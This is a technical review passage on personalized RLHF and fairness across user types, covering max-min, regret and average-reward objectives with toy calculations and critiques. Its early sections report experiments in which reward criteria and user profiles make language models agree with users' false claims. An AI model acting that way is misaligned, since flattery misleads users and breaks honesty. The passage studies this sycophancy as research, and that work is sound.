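The training experiment shows how optimization can magnify a small bias in a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. For each value, a language model wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps in each of 41 conditions, one for each set of criteria and one with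 a neutral judge.

On average, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite criteria and 37.9 percent for those trained with the neutral judge. For all 20 values, training to show the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training on its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. With 20 values drawn at random, the gaps went in both directions, so the effect comes from particular criteria and not from rewarding values in general.

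These rewards were the same for every user, so only the mechanism carries over to personalized rewards. If a reward slightly favors agreement, more training produces more agreement. A reward model such as P-GenRM, which generates criteria from a user's past choices, could easily include "validates the user's views" for someone who tends to choose flattering answers.

The last experiment put profiles in the prompts of 14 models. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user had little effect. For sycophancy, an accurate profile is therefore riskier than a wrong one, because the model can use it to infer what the user would like to hear.

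A long conversation about mathematics and science lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so prompt length does not explain the profile's effect. Placing such a conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect from 7.0 to 3.9 points. The rate rose about as much for high-stakes claims (7.0 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.9 points). The synthetic users stated their views more plainly than real people do, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect smaller effects in practice.

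A separate quality score that is the same for every type, as in PARPO, can help here too. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim half the time, and the reward for the user's type is 2 points higher for agreement than for correction. With β at 0.5, the optimized policy agrees 98 percent of the time. Deducting 1 point for endorsing a falsehood only lowers this to 88 percent, while deducting 4 points lowers it to 2 percent. The deduction has to exceed the user's preference for agreement, and it requires a judge that can recognize the falsehood.

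Poddar and colleagues suggest letting the developer name topics on which the model should not personalize, and using disagreement between types as a warning sign. Checking for disagreement would catch a political slant that some users like and others hate, but it would miss flattery that every type enjoys.

### Who bears the errors

None of these studies measures whether a system misidentifies users with rare preferences more often than others, and the usual test data would make this hard to measure. In the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P, for instance, both types label the same comparisons, so neither is rare.

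A system that infers users' types is likely to misidentify users of a rare type more often than others. Suppose the system knows that 90 percent of users are type A and 10 percent are type B. By Bayes' rule, a user who picks D over S is only 45 percent likely to be type B. A system that acts on the likeliest type after one question would therefore treat every user as type A. It would be right 90 percent of the time but would misidentify every type-B user. After two questions, it would misidentify 22 percent of type-B users and 1 percent of type-A users.

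Averaging the reward over the posterior helps, but it can still leave a user worse off than no optimization would. With β at 0.5 and one question, type A gets an expected reward of 1.78, while type B gets 1.11, less than the 1.17 B would get from the reference model. The question still helps B, because without it the policy optimized for the average user would give B only 0.57 and A the same 1.78.

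A rare type is also at a disadvantage because the reward model is trained on fewer of its choices and so learns its scores less accurately. The replacement test by Liu and colleagues has a related limitation, because it covers only the 87.5 percent of records for which they could find three close matches. The excluded records are presumably the unusual ones, for which a stranger's data would be the worst substitute.

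In the sycophancy tests, false answers went more often to the users least likely to question them. With no user profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of messages from users who invited it.

Researchers who simulate users could measure the effect on rare types without much difficulty, because they already know each user's true type. They could make some types ten times as common as others and report the misidentification rate and final reward for each type. The average reward over all users can hide harm to rare types, since it can rise even when the rarest type ends up worse off than it would be with no personalization.

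## Training one policy for the worst-off type

Every method so far uses at least a guess about the user's type. Sometimes the system has nothing to base a guess on, as with an anonymous visitor's first message or a service that keeps no history. In other cases everyone has to get the same model. A tax office may not want its answers to depend on who is asking, and a reply in a group chat has to serve both type A and type B. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adds that information about users can be misleading even when a system has it. In these situations, the developers have to choose one policy and decide how much each type should count in its training.

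### The egalitarian rule

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has a rule for protecting whoever does worst. The egalitarian rule, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from the economist Amartya Sen, is to make the worst-off member of society as well off as possible. For a language model it gives the max-min reward objective:

max over π of { min over z of E_π[r(x, y, z)] } − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

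In the toy case with β at 0.5, the best policy under this objective is again the one that weights A's and B's scores equally and gives each type 1.29, no matter how few users belong to type B. This protects small groups, but it also lets a tiny group determine the policy everyone else gets.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists utilitarian and Nash alternatives to the egalitarian objective. The utilitarian objective adds up everyone's reward, and the Nash objective multiplies the rewards together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that ordinary RLHF also combines people's preferences, but implicitly, by training a reward model on pooled labels, and that methods like MaxMin-RLHF make the choice of rule more explicit.

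### What a single reward costs a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues' argument for max-min starts from their impossibility theorem for single rewards. They define the *alignment gap* of a type u as the difference between two penalized rewards: what u gets from a policy optimized for u alone, and what u gets from the policy optimized for the pooled reward. The theorem puts this gap at no less than

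[λ_ψ / (64 β² L_π)] · ε(1 − η(u)) / D².

The two terms that matter most are η(u) and ε. The first is u's share of the feedback, so the bound rises as the group shrinks. The second measures how unusual u's preferences are. With two groups, it is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it is how much further u lies from some group j than any other group does. A weaker KL penalty also raises the bound, through the β² term, because the policy then optimizes the wrong reward more strongly. The rest are technical constants. D limits the size of the reward's features, λ_ψ is small when some features nearly duplicate others, and L_π is a smoothness constant.

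The printed formula has ε and 1 − η(u) to the first power. The proof uses a squared distance, so both should probably be squared. Neither can exceed 1, so squaring them would weaken the bound without changing its direction.

In the toy case, suppose 80 percent of the feedback comes from type A and 20 percent from type B, and users compare each pair of responses equally often. The pooled reward is then 1.04 for S, 0.94 for M and 0 for D. The best policy under this reward gives type A an expected reward of 1.66 and type B 0.76, which is below the 1.17 that B gets from the reference model. The alignment gap is 0.06 for A and 0.96 for B.

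"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the gap compares a shared policy with one made for a single type, and no shared policy can match that for both A and B. The max-min policy leaves each type with a gap of 0.39, as does the pooled reward when A and B supply equal amounts of feedback. When the groups are unequal, max-min helps the minority but makes the majority worse off, with B's gap falling from 0.96 to 0.39 and A's rising from 0.06 to 0.39.

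*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the same harm to averaging in reward learning and argues that interventions after deployment address only its effects. Max-min training starts earlier, since it needs a separate reward for each type.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF learns those rewards by expectation-maximization, as in EM-DPO, but it assigns each user entirely to the cluster whose reward model makes all of that user's choices most probable. In the toy case, a user who picked S over D once would count fully as type A, despite a 12 percent chance of being type B.

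The developers choose the number of clusters, and a spurious cluster can do a lot of damage under this objective. Suppose some users have no preference and click at random, and the algorithm gives them their own cluster with an arbitrary score, say 0.5, for every response. No policy can raise that score, so they are always the worst-off type. The policy can only help them by avoiding the KL penalty, which means staying at the reference model. A and B would then each drop from 1.29 to 1.17.

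Policy training then repeats two steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected reward for each type and find the lowest.
2. Make one PPO update toward the reward of that type, with the usual KL penalty.

In the toy case, an update toward A leaves B worse off, so the next update goes toward B. If the updates are small, the policy stays close to the compromise. If the algorithm optimized fully for the worst-off type each time, the policy would swing between the best policy for A and the best policy for B, and one type would always get 0.42.

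Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF by training GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80 percent of comparisons favored positive sentiment and 20 percent favored brevity. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This case is easier than the toy case, where A and B have no first choice in common. Here the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both.

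The larger test used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users from three pairs of groups. With 60 training users split evenly between two groups, the clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then varied the ratio of the groups in one pair to see how imbalance affects a single reward model. The model's accuracy for the second group fell from 70.4 percent at 1:1 to 42 percent at 10:1, worse than guessing.

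The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy to the original Tulu2-7B, judging by the preferences of each group.

| Training | Pair 1, first group | Pair 1, second group | Pair 2, first | Pair 2, second | Pair 3, first | Pair 3, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50% | 60.00% | 54.50% | 56.00% | 57.78% | 55.56% |
| One reward, groups at 1:1 | 56.00% | 51.97% | 53.73% | 54.00% | 55.85% | 52.62% |
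| One reward, groups at 10:1 | 55.11% | 45.08% | 53.96% | 45.98% | 56.00% | 45.00% |

At 10:1, the single reward made the model worse for the minority in all three pairs, and MaxMin-RLHF beat it there by 10 to 15 points. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its rewards from evenly split users, so the single reward at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beats that by an average of 4.3 points for the second groups and 1.4 for the first. With only 50 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the consistency across the three pairs is better evidence than any one figure. No first group did worse under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 1:1 reward, so these groups may also have been easier to please together than A and B are.

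### Finding the weights first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that methods which alternate between updating a policy and updating the weights on its objectives are unstable and may not converge. These methods also have to generate new responses repeatedly as the policy changes. Max-min has an equivalent form, its *dual*, in which developers find the right weights on the types before training the policy.

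The derivation takes three steps. First, replace the worst-off type by the worst weighted average of types. For a fixed policy, the lowest possible average puts all the weight on the type with the lowest reward, so nothing changes:

max over π of min over w of E_π[Σ_z w_z r(x, y, z)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to one.

The second step swaps the max and the min, which the minimax theorem allows because the expression is linear in w and concave in π. The outer problem now chooses the weights w, and the policy is the best response to them.

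Third, solve for the policy. With w fixed, this is the ordinary problem from the first section with the reward r_w = Σ_z w_z r(x, y, z), so the best policy is π_ref · exp(r_w/β) / Z_w. For this policy, r_w − β log(π/π_ref) equals β log Z_w for every response, so that is also the maximum value. What remains is to choose the weights that minimize

β · E_x[ log Z_w(x) ], where Z_w(x) is the average of exp(r_w(x, y)/β) over responses from the reference model.

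This function of the weights is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. Its slope in the direction of w_z is type z's expected reward under the policy for those weights, so each step moves weight from types with higher expected reward to types with lower expected reward. To find the weights, the developers need only one batch of responses from the reference model, scored for every type. They then train a single policy on the weighted reward with PPO, GRPO or DPO.

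Huang and colleagues developed this method for a related problem, in which a model must be as helpful as possible while reaching a set level of safety. The weight on safety stabilized after about 600 prompts, but it was too high when they sampled fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. The average of exp(r/β) depends heavily on rare high-scoring responses, which a small sample tends to miss. With 1,000 prompts and 128 responses each, the method predicted the results of training well. At one setting it predicted a safety gain of 2.82 points, and the trained model's gain had a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.49 to 3.07.

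### Can one type get all the weight?

Huang and colleagues suggest an even shorter method for max-min. In an appendix, they remark that the solution always puts all the weight on one type. If so, a developer could compute the log-partition value for each type separately and train on the reward of the type with the lowest value. They did not test this and left it for future work.

The toy case shows that the remark does not hold in general. The table gives the dual value and what each type gets from the resulting policy for three choices of weights, with β = 0.5.

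| Weight on A | Weight on B | β log Z_w | A's reward | B's reward | Worst-off type's reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.23 |

The minimum is in the interior, at even weights, where the dual value equals what the worst-off type gets. The shortcut compares only the two single-type solutions, which both have a value of 1.61, and picks one arbitrarily. If it picks A, type B gets 0.42. That policy scores 0.20 on the max-min objective, while the reference model scores 1.17 without any training.

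The mistake of assuming that a single type suffices probably comes from swapping the minimum and the maximum. Before the swap, the minimum over weights is taken for a fixed policy, so a single type is enough. After the swap, the policy adapts to the weights, and the function to minimize is convex. Its minimum can be anywhere, not only at a corner, where one type has all the weight.

Son and colleagues show that, at the solution, every type with a positive weight gets the same expected reward, and a type with zero weight gets at least as much. So one type can take all the weight only if it is still the worst off under its own best policy. In the toy case, this would happen if all of B's scores were at least 1.42 points higher, an offset that comparisons can't determine.

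*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers a type-conditioned policy, which takes preference weights as input and is trained against an adversary that chooses the weights. A policy that is optimal against the adversary can still fall short of the best trade-off for some types with other weights. Optimality against the adversary and the best trade-off for every type coincide if every mixture of available policies is also available and the relevant weights are all positive, but the paper calls this an idealization for a single network.

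### Mixing policies that already exist

If the developers already have one policy per type, they may not need to train another. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, mix the existing policies by multiplying their probabilities:

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂ · … · π_K(y | x)^w_K.

This product is the best policy for the weighted reward, just as it is when the reward is averaged over a posterior. Equal weights in the toy case therefore give exactly the max-min policy.

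MPO uses DPO's implied score, β · log(π_k/π_ref), as the reward of type k. With this reward, the penalized objective for type k simplifies to −β · KL(π ‖ π_k), so the max-min policy minimizes the largest divergence from any personal policy. Each type's best achievable value is zero, so MPO also minimizes the largest shortfall from that best value, which is the min-max regret objective. Adding 10 points to all of B's scores would therefore not change the policy, but doubling them would.

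*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves that under some penalties other than KL, any rule for mixing policies can do arbitrarily badly. Those penalties let a policy give a response zero probability, and a zero doesn't show whether the response was slightly bad or terrible. The KL penalty never reduces a probability to zero, so the probabilities still reflect how bad each response was.

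MPO finds the weights by sampling responses from the reference model and repeatedly multiplying each weight by an exponential of its negative gradient. The printed algorithm leaves out a division by π_ref that the paper's formula for the objective requires, so a correct implementation follows the formula.

Wang, Gui and colleagues repeated the film-review task with Llama-3.2-3B, and the weight on sentiment settled at 0.386, so the solution was again in the interior. In a second test, which illustrates the zero-weight case, they trained Qwen2.5-7B separately to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and then combined the three policies. With β at 0.1, humor got almost no weight because the harmless policy was already humorous enough.

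GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each combined policy with the reference model. The table shows each policy's lowest win rate across the three objectives. Reward Soups takes an equally weighted average of the three models' parameters.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO had the highest minimum in both settings, but at β = 0.1 it still lost to the reference model on helpfulness more often than it won. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is also confounded, because MaxMin-RLHF used three public reward models, while MPO's policies were trained with DPO. In addition, one user could want all three objectives in the same response, so they aren't equivalent to three types of user.

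MPO reduces training but needs more memory and computation during generation, because the system has to keep all K policies in memory and run each of them for every token. The formula applies to whole responses, so a decoder that mixes next-token probabilities and rescales them at each step only approximates it.

### Max-min during decoding

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), from Son and colleagues, solves the max-min problem anew while the model writes. Like Controlled Decoding, it needs a value network, here with a separate prediction for each objective. At each step, RMOD

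1. samples K possible continuations of B tokens each from the fixed model,
2. predicts the value of each continuation for each objective,
3. finds the weights that minimize the log-partition function over these K samples, and
4. keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value.

If B covers the whole response, this is best-of-K with worst-case weights.

MaxMin-RLHF compares the types' average rewards over all prompts, so a policy can favor type A on recipes and type B on questions about work as long as the averages are equal. RMOD is stricter because it protects the worst-off objective within each response. This rules out such trades, even when they are sensible because A cares more about recipes and B cares more about work.

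The experiments used the small model Gemma-2-2B with K and B both set to 16. On HH-RLHF, the two objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o rated each response on both, and a response won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower of the two ratings for the reference model's response.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 3.28 |
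| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Controlled Decoding with equal weights | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| GRPO with equal weights | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% | 0.32 |

Finding the weights makes RMOD less than 4.5 percent slower than ordinary Controlled Decoding, but both methods take about ten times as long as the unsteered model. RMOD leads equal weights by 1.5 points, and even with all 1,024 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about that size. The lead was larger when reward models judged the responses. Fine-tuning a model on RMOD's responses looks like the best trade-off here, since the tuned model keeps most of the gain and runs in a tenth of the time.

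Son and colleagues report that stronger steering concentrates the weight on one objective, while weak steering leaves the weights nearly equal. The exact solution can do the opposite. Suppose the reference model in the toy case writes S half the time, M a third and D a sixth, so that it serves A better than B. When steering is weak, with β at 2, the policy can't move far enough to close the gap, and type B gets all the weight. As steering gets stronger, A's weight rises to 0.36 with β at 0.5 and 0.47 with β at 0.1. The algorithm probably causes the reported pattern, because it starts from equal weights and makes a limited number of updates, which are smaller when steering is weak. If so, weak steering with RMOD helps the worst-off objective less than the exact solution would, and more updates would help.

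They also built a training version called Maxmin-GRPO. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, finds the objective with the lowest average reward in the group, and computes the GRPO advantages from that reward alone. GRPO's normalization removes differences in offset and scale from the update, but Maxmin-GRPO chooses the worst objective before this step, using the raw scores. If one reward model's scores run lower than another's, Maxmin-GRPO will keep training on that objective even when the policy already does well on it.

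Son and colleagues tested RMOD with up to 10 objectives, including autonomy, justice and compassion, on ValuePrism, a dataset about human values. RMOD achieved a higher worst-case reward than equal weights throughout, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as the number of objectives grew.

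## Worst-case reward, worst-case regret or average reward

When everyone has to get the same policy, a developer can maximize the reward of the worst-off type (max-min reward), minimize the largest *regret*, or maximize the average reward across types. A type's regret is how far its reward falls short of what its own best policy would give it. In the toy case, all three objectives lead to the same policy because A and B are symmetric. They lead to very different policies when one type is harder to please.

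### A type that is hard to please

We now replace type B with a type C, which scores S at 0, M at 0.3 and D at 0.4. C ranks the responses in the same order as B but cares much less which one it gets. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the KL penalty and assume that A and C are equally common.

The average score is 1 for S, 0.9 for M and 0.2 for D, so the policy with the highest average reward always gives S. Type A then gets 2 and type C gets 0.

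Max-min reward leads to almost the opposite policy, because C can never get more than 0.4 and is therefore the worst-off type under any policy that A likes. If the policy gives M with probability m and D otherwise, A gets 1.5m and C gets 0.4 − 0.1m. These are equal at m = 0.25, so the max-min policy gives D 75 percent of the time, and each type gets 0.375.

Min-max regret measures each type's reward against the best it could get, which is 2 for A and 0.4 for C. If the policy gives S with probability s and M otherwise, A's regret is 0.5 − 0.5s and C's is 0.1 + 0.3s. These are equal at s = 0.5, so the policy gives S and M half the time each. A then gets 1.75 and C gets 0.15, each 0.25 below its best.

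Adding 1 to all of C's scores changes none of C's choices, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. The average-reward and regret policies also stay the same, but the max-min policy now gives M 87.5 percent of the time and D 12.5 percent. On the original scale, A's reward rises from 0.375 to 1.31 and C's falls from 0.375 to 0.31.

Max-min reward therefore depends on a constant that the data do not fix. Adding −0.4 to C's scores produces a policy that always gives D, adding 1.2 produces one that always gives M, and adding 2 produces one that always gives S. If the developers don't choose the constant, the details of reward-model training will set it by accident.

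The table shows max-min policies for several ways of lining up the two types' scores. The rewards are on the original scale.

| How the scores line up | Max-min policy | A's reward | C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type's worst response scores 0 (the original scores) | 25% M, 75% D | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| The reference model earns the same average from both types | 83% M, 17% D | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| C's original scores plus 1 | 87.5% M, 12.5% D | 1.31 | 0.31 |
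| Each type's best response scores the same | 50% S, 50% M | 1.75 | 0.15 |

The last row is the min-max regret policy. Minimizing worst-case regret is the same as maximizing worst-case reward after shifting each type's rewards so that every type has the same best reward. Regret is the difference between two rewards for the same type, so the unknown constant in that type's rewards cancels.

### The case against regret

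Computing regret requires each type's best policy, so developers have to train one policy per type before training the shared one. If a type has little data and the policy trained for it is poor, its measured regret will be too small, and training the shared policy will give that type too little weight.

Minimizing worst-case regret can also leave a type with very little reward. In the example, C gets 0.15, which is 38 percent of its best reward, while A gets 88 percent of its best. C can never lose more than 0.4, so its losses are rarely large compared with A's.

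The size of those losses is uncertain because C may care more than its inconsistent choices suggest, like the hurried type-B users described earlier. If C's true scores were five times as large, they would equal B's, and the regret policy would always give M. Using regret therefore still leaves the policy dependent on the scale of the scores, even though it removes the dependence on the constant.

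A further objection to worst-case regret is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. The largest regret is 0.4 for always giving S and 0.5 for always giving M, so S is the better of the two. Suppose the model could also write a fourth response that C scores at 1 and A at 0. The largest regrets become 1 for S and 0.7 for M, so M is now better, although both types' scores for S and M are unchanged.

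### Min-max regret aggregation, step by step

Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret to combine the separate policies that EM-DPO trains for each type. With π_k as the best policy for type k, the regret of a shared policy π is

R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[r(x, y, z_k)] − E_π[r(x, y, z_k)].

The shared policy minimizes the largest regret plus the usual KL penalty:

min over π of { max over k of [R_k(π)]⁺ } + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

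The superscript plus replaces negative values with zero. Regret can be negative because the KL penalty keeps each π_k close to the reference model, so another policy may earn more reward than π_k. In the original toy case with β = 0.5, A's best policy earns 1.84 and a policy that always gives S earns 2, so the regret is −0.16.

The method needs no reward model, because DPO's implied scores give the same regret as the rewards themselves.

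Optimizing this objective directly means generating new responses throughout training and scoring them under every type's policy. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore tested a lighter version:

1. Start from the reference model and give every type the same weight w_k.
2. Give each user the weight Σ_k w_k γ_ik, where γ_ik is EM-DPO's probability that user i belongs to type k.
3. Train the shared policy with DPO on 250 batches of the weighted comparisons.
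4. Generate responses with the current policy and estimate each type's regret from them.
5. Multiply each w_k by exp(ηR_k), rescale the weights to sum to one, and go back to step 2.

They ran 20 rounds with η at 0.01, a small step size. If one of four types had a regret of 3.5 in every round and the others had none, its weight would rise only from 25 to about 40 percent. Step 3 is also an approximation, because DPO fits a single reward to the weighted comparisons, and that reward is generally not the weighted average of the types' rewards.

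A third version trains nothing new and picks one of the existing policies at random for each response, with probabilities that minimize the largest regret. Finding these probabilities means solving a small zero-sum game, which a standard algorithm does quickly. But the mixture can't produce a compromise that none of the existing policies produces. In the example, A's best policy always gives S and C's always gives D, so the best mixture gives S five times out of six and never gives M. A gets 1.67 and C gets 0.07, and both would do better with half S and half M.

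The table shows the largest regret across types when the lighter version is tested with Mistral-7B. The data are the opinion polls and simulated personalities from the EM-DPO experiments.

| Policy | Opinion polls | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |
| One ordinary DPO policy | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Min-max regret aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the method reduced the largest regret by 46 percent on the poll data and by 17 percent on the personality data. Another type's regret on the personality data rose from 1.46 to 1.74, which is consistent with an objective that depends only on the worst case.

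These figures measure regret with the same implied scores that the method optimizes, and no independent judge rated the responses. The types also seem to be the clusters that EM-DPO found, since the results table for the personality data has four types and the simulation had three personalities. A low regret therefore shows that the shared policy comes close to the learned policies on those policies' own implied scores, but it may still serve real groups of users poorly. EM-DPO's policies for the personalities were also not very accurate.

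### Weighting groups by their loss

An earlier paper, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses neither rewards nor regrets. It minimizes the largest DPO loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the policy's implied scores predict a group's choices. The method assumes that developers already know each user's group. At each step it samples a comparison, raises the weight of that comparison's group according to the loss, and updates the policy in proportion to the new weight. It also corrects for group size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage.

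Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change this loss. However, the lowest possible loss depends on how consistently people choose. Even a perfect prediction for S against D has an average loss of 0.37 for type A and 0.67 for type C, whose choices are harder to predict. So Group Robust Preference Optimization would keep moving weight to C even after the policy had fully learned C's preferences.

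The method also puts the user's group in the prompt, so the policy is type-conditioned. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the same policy is then optimal for both the worst-case objective with a KL penalty and the ordinary one. Its responses can differ by group, so no compromise between groups is needed. The weights can therefore help only when training is imperfect, for example because a group has little data or the model has limited capacity.

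In the main test, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on poll answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss instead of DPO's. Their method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing group compared with ordinary training. It moved weight toward the two groups whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. They acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and hard to learn.

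They also give a formula for trading worst-case loss against average loss:

(1 − χ) · Σ_g μ_g L_g + χ · max over g of L_g.

L_g is the loss of group g, μ_g is its fixed weight, and χ runs from 0 (average only) to 1 (worst case only). Each group's total weight is at least (1 − χ)μ_g, which limits how much influence a single difficult group can have. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ open.

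The same blend works for rewards. With A and C weighted equally, the best policy always gives S when χ is below 0.25 and always gives M when χ is between 0.25 and 0.875. Above 0.875, the max-min policy is best. So even a fairly strong concern for the worst-off type leads to M, where A's reward is 1.5 and C's is 0.3.

### One family of objectives

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, treat average and worst-case reward as two ends of a single family. If type i gets expected reward R_i and has weight α_i, the quantity to maximize is

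(Σ_i α_i R_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

Lower values of p give more influence to types with low rewards. The table shows the best policies for A and C with equal weights.

| p | Policy | A's reward | C's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average reward) | Always S | 2 | 0 |
| 0 (product of the rewards) | Always M | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 82% M, 18% D | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| −∞ (worst-case reward) | 25% M, 75% D | 0.375 | 0.375 |

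For p below 1, the best policy is no longer a simple product of the types' own policies. Xiong and Singh instead define a target set of all reward combinations for which the formula gives at least some value c. They then repeatedly compute the current rewards, find the nearest point in the target set, and use the direction to that point as the weights for an ordinary weighted-average problem.

Suppose the target is a reward of at least 0.375 for both A and C. A policy that always gives S earns 2 for A and 0 for C. The nearest point in the target set to (2, 0) is (2, 0.375), so the next round puts all the weight on C. Over many rounds, the weights settle where both types reach the target. If the developers already have one policy per objective, each round can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, without further training.

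The formula requires nonnegative rewards, so the unknown constant matters here too. Xiong and Singh fix it by convention, assuming that a chosen baseline policy earns the same average reward on every objective. This is the second row of the earlier table on lining up scores, and under it max-min maximizes the smallest gain over the baseline. Min-max regret also belongs to the family, with p = −∞ and every type's best reward set to the same value.

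Xiong and Singh tested their method on Llama-2-7B, combining harmlessness with humor or helpfulness. For a single group of users, they report better worst-case results than MaxMin-RLHF, but this holds for only one of the two pairs of objectives. Their lowest reward was higher for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03, compared with −0.14 for MaxMin-RLHF) but slightly lower for harmlessness and humor (1.10, compared with 1.15). When two groups had different targets for the same pair of objectives, their method came closer to meeting both targets than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in 7 of 10 settings.

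### What the average requires

A clear technical advantage of the average is that it ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules with this property, up to an added constant, among those that combine the types' scores for a response into a single score. This excludes max-min reward and the product of rewards. The result doesn't cover regret, which also depends on how each type scores other responses.

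But the average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. Suppose people choose one response over another 55 percent of the time. Everyone might value it 0.2 points more, or three quarters of people might value it 1 point more and the other quarter 5 points less, which makes the average gap −0.5. Both populations produce the same 55 percent, however many people answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who always pick their favorite, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any preference model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the reward gap.

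Ordinary DPO on pooled comparisons doesn't maximize average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One type scores a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type swaps the long and short scores, and the third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries tie for the highest average, 1.33, but DPO ranks the medium one first because it narrowly wins its comparisons with both.

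The average reward becomes learnable when every annotator's type is known. Suppose one annotator of each type judges each pair, and the developers keep only the pairs on which they all agree. In the A and C example, both types pick S over M 26.5 percent of the time and both pick M 21.7 percent of the time. The ratio is 1.22, and its logarithm is 0.2, exactly the sum of A's gap of 0.5 and C's gap of −0.3. Fitting DPO to these pairs, with an adjustment for the number of types, recovers the policy for the average reward.

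However, this method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss that trains the policy directly on such data and reliably finds the right answer must also discard these pairs. If ten types each chose almost at random, all ten would agree on only about 0.2 percent of pairs.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. However, they drew new votes for each pair until the three types agreed, and the experiment doesn't count the discarded votes.

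Shirali and colleagues suggest instead learning a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. Developers who already have a type-conditioned reward can do this directly, but they still have to decide whether a point of reward means the same for A as for C.

### A test with shared and opposing biases

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) compared several of these methods on a different task, removing annotators' biases from a trained policy. They added signatures to responses and simulated 60 annotators in three classes of 20. All three classes favored names associated with women. Two classes also favored names associated with Black people, and the third had the opposite racial bias.

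Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO, learns how much a declared attribute raises a response's score for each annotator, and fits this along with the policy. They compared it with EM-DPO followed by min-max regret aggregation, and with Group-DRO, the older reweighting approach that Group Robust Preference Optimization builds on. The table shows how often the trained policy chose each kind of name, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model. The reference model chose each about half the time.

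| Method | Woman-coded name | Bias removed | Black-coded name | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 96% | – | 99% | – |
| Group-DRO | 93% | 8% | 94% | 11% |
| EM-DPO with min-max regret | 92% | 9% | 70% | 61% |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 55% | 89% | 61% | 81% |

If every type favors a woman's name, supplying one is the correct behavior under both max-min reward and min-max regret, so this comparison doesn't fairly test how well a policy serves the worst-off type. It does show that protecting minorities won't remove a bias that every type shares.

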